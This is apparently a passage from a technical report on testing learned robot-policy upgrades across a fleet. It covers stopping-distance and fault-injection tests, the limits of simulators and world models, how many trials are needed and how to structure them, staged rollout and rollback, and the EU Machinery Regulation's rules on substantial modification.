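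Epson's *Stopping Time and Stopping Distance at Emergency Stop* reports tests at 33%, 66% and 100% of maximum speed, load and arm extension. Each test moves only one joint, but a learned policy often moves several at once. Doosan Robotics' *Measurement Methods and Conditions* warns that moving several joints together can lengthen the stopping distance, so engineers should also measure stops from the new policy's fastest movements with the arm extended. They can find these movements in simulation, as for the contact tests.

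For the test, engineers push a dummy into the scanner's field while the robot moves at full speed with its heaviest load. A high-speed camera records when the dummy enters and when the robot comes to rest. COVR's *Maintain safe distance* (2021), a test protocol for robot arms, also requires a device that measures braking distance and stopping time. If the camera and the safety controller share a clock, engineers can measure reaction time and braking time separately and see which has changed.

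Engineers should repeat the test on the most worn robots in the fleet, at the end of a shift, with delay added to the monitor's network. They should raise the delay in steps to just below the cut-off, then go past it to check that the robot stops on its own. They can also delay messages to the policy in the same runs. If that lengthens the reaction time, the monitor is less separate from the policy than its designers believed.

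Repeated stops on one robot provide less evidence than the same number spread across a fleet, because they all use the same brakes. Yang and colleagues give a correction for test runs that share conditions in this way:

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the total number of stops, m is the number per robot, and ρ is the correlation between stops on the same robot. With 20 stops on each of 15 robots and ρ = 0.1, the 300 stops provide about as much information as 103 independent stops. If none exceeds the limit, the true rate of overlong stops could still be as high as about 2.9% at 95% confidence, compared with 1% for 300 independent stops.

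If one robot stops much later than the others, the company can repair its brakes, lower its speed limit or enlarge its safety zone. A safety distance based on the fleet's average would be too short for people near that robot.

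## Testing an upgrade before and during its release to a fleet

A company with a hundred robots can't measure stopping distance, contact force and motor temperature on every robot before each upgrade, so it has to choose which tests to run, in what order, and on how many robots. *Physical AI* describes one testing procedure for a fleet of laboratory robots that handle vials and are about to receive a new policy for opening caps.

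The procedure is a proposal for a hypothetical fleet, so it provides no evidence of how many faults each step would catch. Amazon tested new MK30 software at its range, but public accounts of the crashes do not include the test results Amazon required before releasing software to customers' drones.

### Fixing the configuration

Engineers first list everything that has to work together on the robot. For the cap-opening upgrade, this includes the policy's weights (the numbers the network has learned), the program that prepares its camera images, the units and scaling of its commands, the controller gains, the motor firmware and the supported hardware versions. Each robot also has its own calibration for its camera, tool and force sensor, so engineers have to check these values on that robot and can't copy them from another.

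Two parts that are each correct can be dangerous together. If a new policy gives joint angles in degrees and the old controller reads them as radians, a command to turn 5 degrees becomes one to turn 286 degrees. Shehata's dancing robot fell because of a similar mismatch between a correct network and wrong joint settings. Test results therefore apply to the whole configuration, and even a firmware update can invalidate some of them.

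The interface checks cover units, limits, and repeated or missing messages. Suppose a robot puts a vial in its holder and the message confirming this gets lost. If the control program repeats the request, the robot may reach for a vial that is no longer there. If the lost message confirmed a dose of liquid, the robot may deliver a second dose. *Physical AI* recommends giving every request its own ID number and looking at the vials again before retrying.

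### Replay, simulation and the test bench

Log replay shows where the old and new policies would give different commands for the same recorded images. In simulation, unlike in replay, the new policy's movements change what it sees next, so engineers can follow an error to its outcome. They can also test the policy with an out-of-date vial position or a duplicate request.

The hardware-in-the-loop test then runs the real firmware on the robot's real electronics. It can reveal messages piling up, two programs competing for one processor, or a slow watchdog, a timer that should trigger a fallback when a program stops responding. *Physical AI* advises engineers to record which physical parts the test included, because a hardware-in-the-loop test may still use simulated sensors and motors. Engineers need physical trials to test gripper friction, camera exposure and the complete robot's stopping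 response.

Some of the most informative faults leave a program appearing to work. For example, engineers can freeze the part of a program that monitors the task while the program keeps sending its heartbeat, a regular message confirming that it is running. A watchdog that checks only for the heartbeat will not react. Engineers can also cut the network and check that the robot rejects old commands when the connection returns.

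The table shows how these tests apply to the five physical differences.

| Difference | Log replay | Simulation | Hardware-in-the-loop test | Supervised trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wear and heat | Real temperatures and currents, but only from the old policy's movements | Weak joints and predicted temperatures, but no unexpected kinds of wear | Real heating and friction in the parts on the bench, but not in the rest of the robot | Hot motors and existing wear, but not the wear that the upgrade will cause over months |
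| Differences between units | Readings from many robots, but not their response to new commands | Varied gains, friction and offsets, but only within the chosen ranges | Real differences between the parts tested, but usually only a few parts | Complete robots, but only those selected |
| Late messages | Recorded delays, but not the extra traffic from the new policy | Any programmed delay, but not how often it will occur | Real processor delays, but often an artificial network | The site's real network, but rarely its worst day |
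| Sensor errors | Real errors that persist realistically, but only in recorded conditions | False readings on demand, but not their true frequency | Real sensor errors if a real sensor is connected, but in a laboratory scene | Real light, dust and surfaces, but only during the trial |
| People nearby | How people behaved around the old policy, but not the new one | Varied body sizes and paths, but scripted behaviour | Real safety sensors and stop signals, but a dummy instead of a person | Real staff, but under supervision and aware of the test |

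### What simulated scores can predict

Simulated scores can help a company decide which version of a policy to try on hardware. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team compared simulated and real results in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025). Its simulator was Veo 2, a video-generation model, further trained on robot recordings. This kind of simulator is often called a world model. It uses the current camera images and the robot's planned poses to generate what the robot's four cameras would see next. The policy reacts to the generated images, and the cycle repeats for eight seconds.

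The researchers ran eight versions of a policy for the two-armed ALOHA 2 robot on 80 combinations of scene and instruction, in generated video and on real robots. Including further tests in altered scenes, they ran more than 1,600 real trials. The simulator ranked the eight versions accurately, and its scores correlated strongly with the real ones, but the simulated success rates were lower than the real rates.

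The study measures ranking errors with the mean maximum rank violation:

MMRV = (1/n) Σ_i max_j V_ij

Here n is the number of policies. V_ij is the difference between the real success rates of policies i and j if the simulator ranks them in the wrong order, and 0 otherwise. Suppose three policies succeed in 90%, 80% and 50% of real attempts but score 60%, 65% and 20% in simulation. The simulator reverses the first two, whose real success rates differ by 0.10, so the MMRV is (0.10 + 0.10 + 0) / 3, or about 0.07.

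If the simulated scores were 65%, 60% and 20%, the MMRV would be zero, although every score would be 20 to 30 points too low. The company could use this simulator to choose the best of the three policies, but not to estimate how often that policy will fail.

Simulated success rates can be too low or too high, so there is no standard correction. In *DREAM* (2026), a simulation rebuilt from real scenes ranked three policies correctly on two tasks, but simulated success was 7 to 14 points below real success in every case but one. Chance alone would rank three policies correctly one time in six, so each task on its own is weak evidence about ranking. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) also found strong correlations between simulated and real scores, but its simulated scores were slightly too high. An error of 7 points hardly matters when choosing between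 policies that succeed 50% and 90% of the time, but it is far too large for deciding whether a robot fails once in 100 attempts or once in 50.

Simulators can also get the type of failure wrong. *WorldFailBench* (2026) tested how accurately seven world models reproduced how often policies failed through bad planning and through bad execution. The average error was between 15.9 and 33.5 percentage points, depending on the model. The type of failure matters for safety, but a success rate counts dropping a vial and hitting a person's hand as one failure each.

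The Veo simulator has trouble with contact, especially with small objects, which limits its use for testing a task like cap opening. In one generated video, an object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling another. The eight-second videos are also far too short to show a motor heating up.

A simulator with these faults can still find dangerous behaviour. The researchers edited hazards into images of the robot's workspace and looked for unsafe movements. When they told the policy to grab a red block quickly, the simulated gripper touched a person's hand. In another scene, the robot closed a laptop with scissors lying on it. They reproduced both failures on a real robot, using props. This search doesn't need an accurate failure rate, because engineers can check each suspected failure on hardware.

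Engineers can also correct simulated scores with a small number of real trials. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) describes a method based on this idea:

estimated success = average simulated score + average of (real score − simulated score)

The first average comes from many simulated runs, and the second from scenes that engineers have run both in simulation and on the robot. Suppose a policy succeeds in 72% of 1,000 simulated runs. In 50 scenes tested both ways, it succeeds in 80% of real attempts and 70% of simulated ones. Adding this 10-point difference to the 72% gives an estimate of 82%.

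The method reduced the number of hardware trials by 20–25% in the study's tests, so most of the trials were still needed. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) points out that it saves no trials when the real and simulated results for the same scene are almost uncorrelated.

### Supervised trials beside the old release

In the vial-robot procedure, a small group of robots then runs the new policy under supervision while others continue with the old one. The group should cover the fleet's hardware versions and workloads, and the trials should include long runs with warm motors. Before the trials, the company sets limits for sample quality, contact force, temperature, human interventions and recovery time.

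Some robots stay on the old release because conditions can change during the rollout. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2024) describes a shirt-folding policy that succeeded in 13 of 20 attempts. After someone reorganized the laboratory, the same policy failed all eight attempts from the same starting positions. A difference that large would occur by chance only about one time in 500. If the laboratory had installed an upgrade on the same day and compared its results with the old ones, it would have blamed the upgrade for the failures.

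Kress-Gazit and colleagues recommend alternating between the policies in one session without telling the evaluator which is running. Otherwise, an evaluator who distrusts the new policy might judge it more strictly. In a fleet trial, alternating between both versions on each robot would also keep differences between robots from distorting the comparison. This is practical only if each robot can switch its whole configuration quickly and safely.

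An upgrade can change how a robot fails without much change in its overall success rate. Kress-Gazit and colleagues compared two policies that had to put an energy bar on a tray, which succeeded in 13 and 14 of 20 attempts respectively. When the first policy failed, it was mostly because it didn't grasp the bar or dropped it too early. The second picked up the bar every time, but sometimes moved away from the tray or put the bar somewhere else. If the object were a hot pan, putting it in the wrong place might be much worse than not picking it up.

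A fleet average can also hide a group of robots that got worse. Suppose 90 robots have a new gripper, 10 have an old one, and all succeed 95% of the time. If an upgrade raises success to 97% with the new gripper but lowers it to 80% with the old one, the fleet's average still rises to 95.3%. *Physical AI* therefore recommends separate results for each configuration.

Human interventions should be counted separately for a similar reason. A robot may complete every task only because someone keeps straightening its vials. Each intervention also puts a person's hands within the robot's reach, often just after something has gone wrong.

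### How many trials are enough

If a robot fails with probability p in each independent trial, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. A company therefore needs about 300 trials without a failure to support a claim that the failure rate is below 1%, and about 3,000 for 0.1%.

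According to *Beyond Binary Success* (2026), practical constraints often limit tests of robot arms to between 10 and 60 trials. Even if no trial fails, the true failure rate could be as high as 26% after 10 trials and 5% after 60.

*CLIFT* (Chen, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) tested successive versions of a policy on a real Unitree G1, with 100 attempts per version on each of three tasks, including packing a box and passing a plate from one hand to the other. Success approached 100% after two rounds of improvement. Even a perfect score in 100 attempts would be consistent with a true failure rate of 3%.

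Each set of attempts also became training data for the next version, and the test conditions stayed the same. Later versions were therefore tested in conditions they had trained on, so their scores could overstate how well they would perform in other conditions. *Physical AI* recommends keeping acceptance trials separate from development runs.

Comparing two versions takes more trials than checking one. For success rates p₁ and p₂, the approximate number of trials per version is

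n = 7.85 · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The factor 7.85 gives a 5% risk of a false alarm and 80% power, meaning that the test detects a real difference four times out of five. To detect a fall from 98% to 95%, a company needs

n = 7.85 × (0.0196 + 0.0475) / 0.0009 ≈ 585

That is 1,170 trials in total, or 39 hours of robot time at two minutes each. Detecting a fall from 98% to 90% would take only about 135 trials per version.

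A difference of three percentage points in the success rate of each step can matter a lot in a long procedure. If a laboratory process has 50 independent steps and each succeeds 98% of the time, the whole process succeeds 36% of the time. At 95% per step, it succeeds only 8% of the time unless the robot or a person corrects the errors.

Engineers can sometimes save trials by running both versions from the same starting positions and comparing the results in pairs. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* gives 57 as the number of pairs needed to detect a difference of 20 percentage points. The number depends on how often the two versions get different results. To detect a fall in success rate from 98% to 95%, engineers need about 260 pairs if the new version fails wherever the old one did and in another 3% of cases. If the two versions' failures are unrelated, they need about 590 pairs, and pairing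 doesn't reduce the number of trials.

Stopping early also saves trials, but it needs a statistical test that allows for repeated checks, such as a sequential test. A team that applies an ordinary 5% test after each of five equal batches, and stops at the first significant result, has about a 14% chance of a false alarm. *AnyRank* (2026) describes a sequential test that ranks several policies with up to 50% fewer hardware trials than other statistically rigorous methods. It can use a simulator's ranking to decide which comparisons to run first. If that ranking is wrong, the test needs more trials, but the final result is no less reliable.

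### Why more trials on one robot do not replace more robots

All these numbers assume independent trials, but trials on one robot share its gears, calibration and cameras. Suppose a new policy succeeds 98% of the time on nine robots in ten and 18% of the time on the tenth, like the two Franka arms. The fleet's average is 90%, but a test on one robot will nearly always give a result close to 98% or 18%, however long it runs.

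The typical error of the estimated fleet average is

error = √( σ²_unit / r + σ²_trial / (r · m) )

Here r is the number of randomly chosen robots and m is the number of trials on each. σ_unit measures how much the robots' true success rates differ, and σ_trial measures the random variation between trials on the same robot. More trials per robot reduce only the second term. In this example, σ²_unit is 0.0576 and σ²_trial is 0.0324. The table shows five ways to divide 300 trials.

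| Robots | Trials on each | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 24 percentage points |
| 3 | 100 | 14 percentage points |
| 10 | 30 | 8 percentage points |
| 30 | 10 | 5 percentage points |
| 300 | 1 | 2 percentage points |

With a million trials on one robot, the typical error would still be 24 points.

A company may care more about finding the bad units than about the average. If one unit in ten is a bad match for the new policy, two randomly chosen test units will both be good 81% of the time (0.9²). For a 95% chance of including at least one bad unit, the company needs 29 test units, because 0.9²⁹ is just under 0.05. In a fleet of 100 robots with ten bad ones, 25 are enough, since each good robot tested leaves a higher share of bad ones among the rest.

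If only one unit in a hundred is a bad match, the required number rises to 299, which is more than many fleets contain. A short check on every robot, such as replaying a recorded movement, would then be more useful than a long test on a few, although it would find only the faults that show up in that movement.

Trials can also depend on each other when a robot works without a reset between them. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a set of simulated industrial tasks, warns that each job starts from the state left by the previous one. One badly placed rack could cause ten failures in a row, so engineers should treat the whole run as one observation or allow for the dependence in their statistics.

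### Stopping, widening or going back

A staged rollout installs the upgrade on more robots over time, but a small first stage can't rule out rare faults. Five robots working 20 hours a day each run for a total of 700 hours in a week. A fault that occurs once in 10,000 hours has only a 7% chance of appearing in that time. Ruling out a rate higher than one in 10,000 hours with 95% confidence takes 30,000 hours without a fault, which is 300 days with five robots or 15 days with a hundred.

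Nobody is likely to wait 300 days before widening a release, so the company has to keep watching for faults after every robot has the upgrade, and it needs a way to stop the whole fleet. At Pendleton, the second MK30 crashed four minutes after the first, so a weekly review of failures would not have prevented the second crash. A serious event, such as unexpected contact with a person, should stop the rollout at once, while a small rise in dropped vials can wait for a statistical test.

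If caps slip more often after the vial-robot upgrade, the company stops the rollout and takes the affected robots out of service. Each robot secures its load and moves to a tested stopping position if it can. Staff hold back any samples whose condition is uncertain, and the company saves the logs and the complete configuration.

To roll back an upgrade, engineers restore the last complete configuration that passed its tests, because restoring only the old policy might create another mismatch, for example with firmware that came with the upgrade. They then check the calibration and have the robot perform a physical acceptance test before it returns to work. Some firmware can't go back to an earlier version, so the company needs a tested recovery method before it begins the release.

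Rolling back an upgrade doesn't undo its physical effects. *Physical AI* notes that a spilled sample stays lost. Similarly, if the upgrade made the robot move faster for several weeks, its gears are more worn when the old policy is restored. The old policy's earlier test results may no longer apply, so the acceptance test should compare the robot's movements and motor currents with measurements from before the upgrade.

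### When EU law requires a new assessment

A company in the European Union also has to work out whether an upgrade legally turns the robot into a new product. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, defines a "substantial modification" by four conditions, all of which have to apply:

- Someone changes the machine, physically or digitally, after it has reached the market or entered service.
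- The manufacturer did not foresee or plan the change.
- The change affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
- The machine then needs either new guards or protective devices that require changes to its safety control system, or additional measures to keep it stable or strong enough.

Whoever makes a substantial modification counts as the manufacturer. They have to repeat the technical documentation and the CE marking process, according to Politis' *Από αρχές 2027 σε εφαρμογή ο νέος Κανονισμός ΕΕ για τα μηχανήματα*, which reports guidance from Cyprus's labour inspectorate. By applying the CE mark, a manufacturer declares that a product meets EU requirements.

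The Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, from the German statutory accident insurers' association (DGUV), confirms that manufacturers must follow the older Machinery Directive until the day before, with no period in which they can choose between the two. Politis gives the date as 14 January, probably from the Regulation's original text, since IBF Solutions, a machinery safety company, describes a July 2023 correction to the Regulation's dates.

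A new cap-opening policy that stays within the speeds and forces the manufacturer has already assessed would probably not be a substantial modification. Raising a factory arm's speed from 1.0 to 1.5 m/s would probably meet all four conditions if the manufacturer never planned for the increase and the factory has to add another scanner and change the safety controller to use it. These are interpretations of the definition, since the Regulation does not apply yet and nobody has tested it on such upgrades.

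Stricter rules cover AI that performs a safety function, such as detecting a person and stopping the robot. Gowling WLG's *UK Machinery Legislation* (2026) says an independent body must certify safety functions based on machine learning with "self-evolving behaviour". It is less clear whether this includes a network that stops learning before release. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) reports that an EU law in force since July 2026 moves the main technical requirements for high-risk AI in machinery from the AI Act into the Machinery Regulation. A policy that only opens caps would probably fall outside these stricter rules if a separate scanner and safety controller stop the robot.

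The definition of a substantial modification is a poor guide to which upgrades need new tests, because it depends partly on the protection a machine needs afterwards. A new walking policy might make a humanoid take 0.3 seconds longer to stop, which lets a person walking towards it come about half a metre closer. If moving a fixed fence is enough to deal with this, the upgrade may not count as substantial, but engineers would still have to measure the new stopping distance to know where to put the fence.
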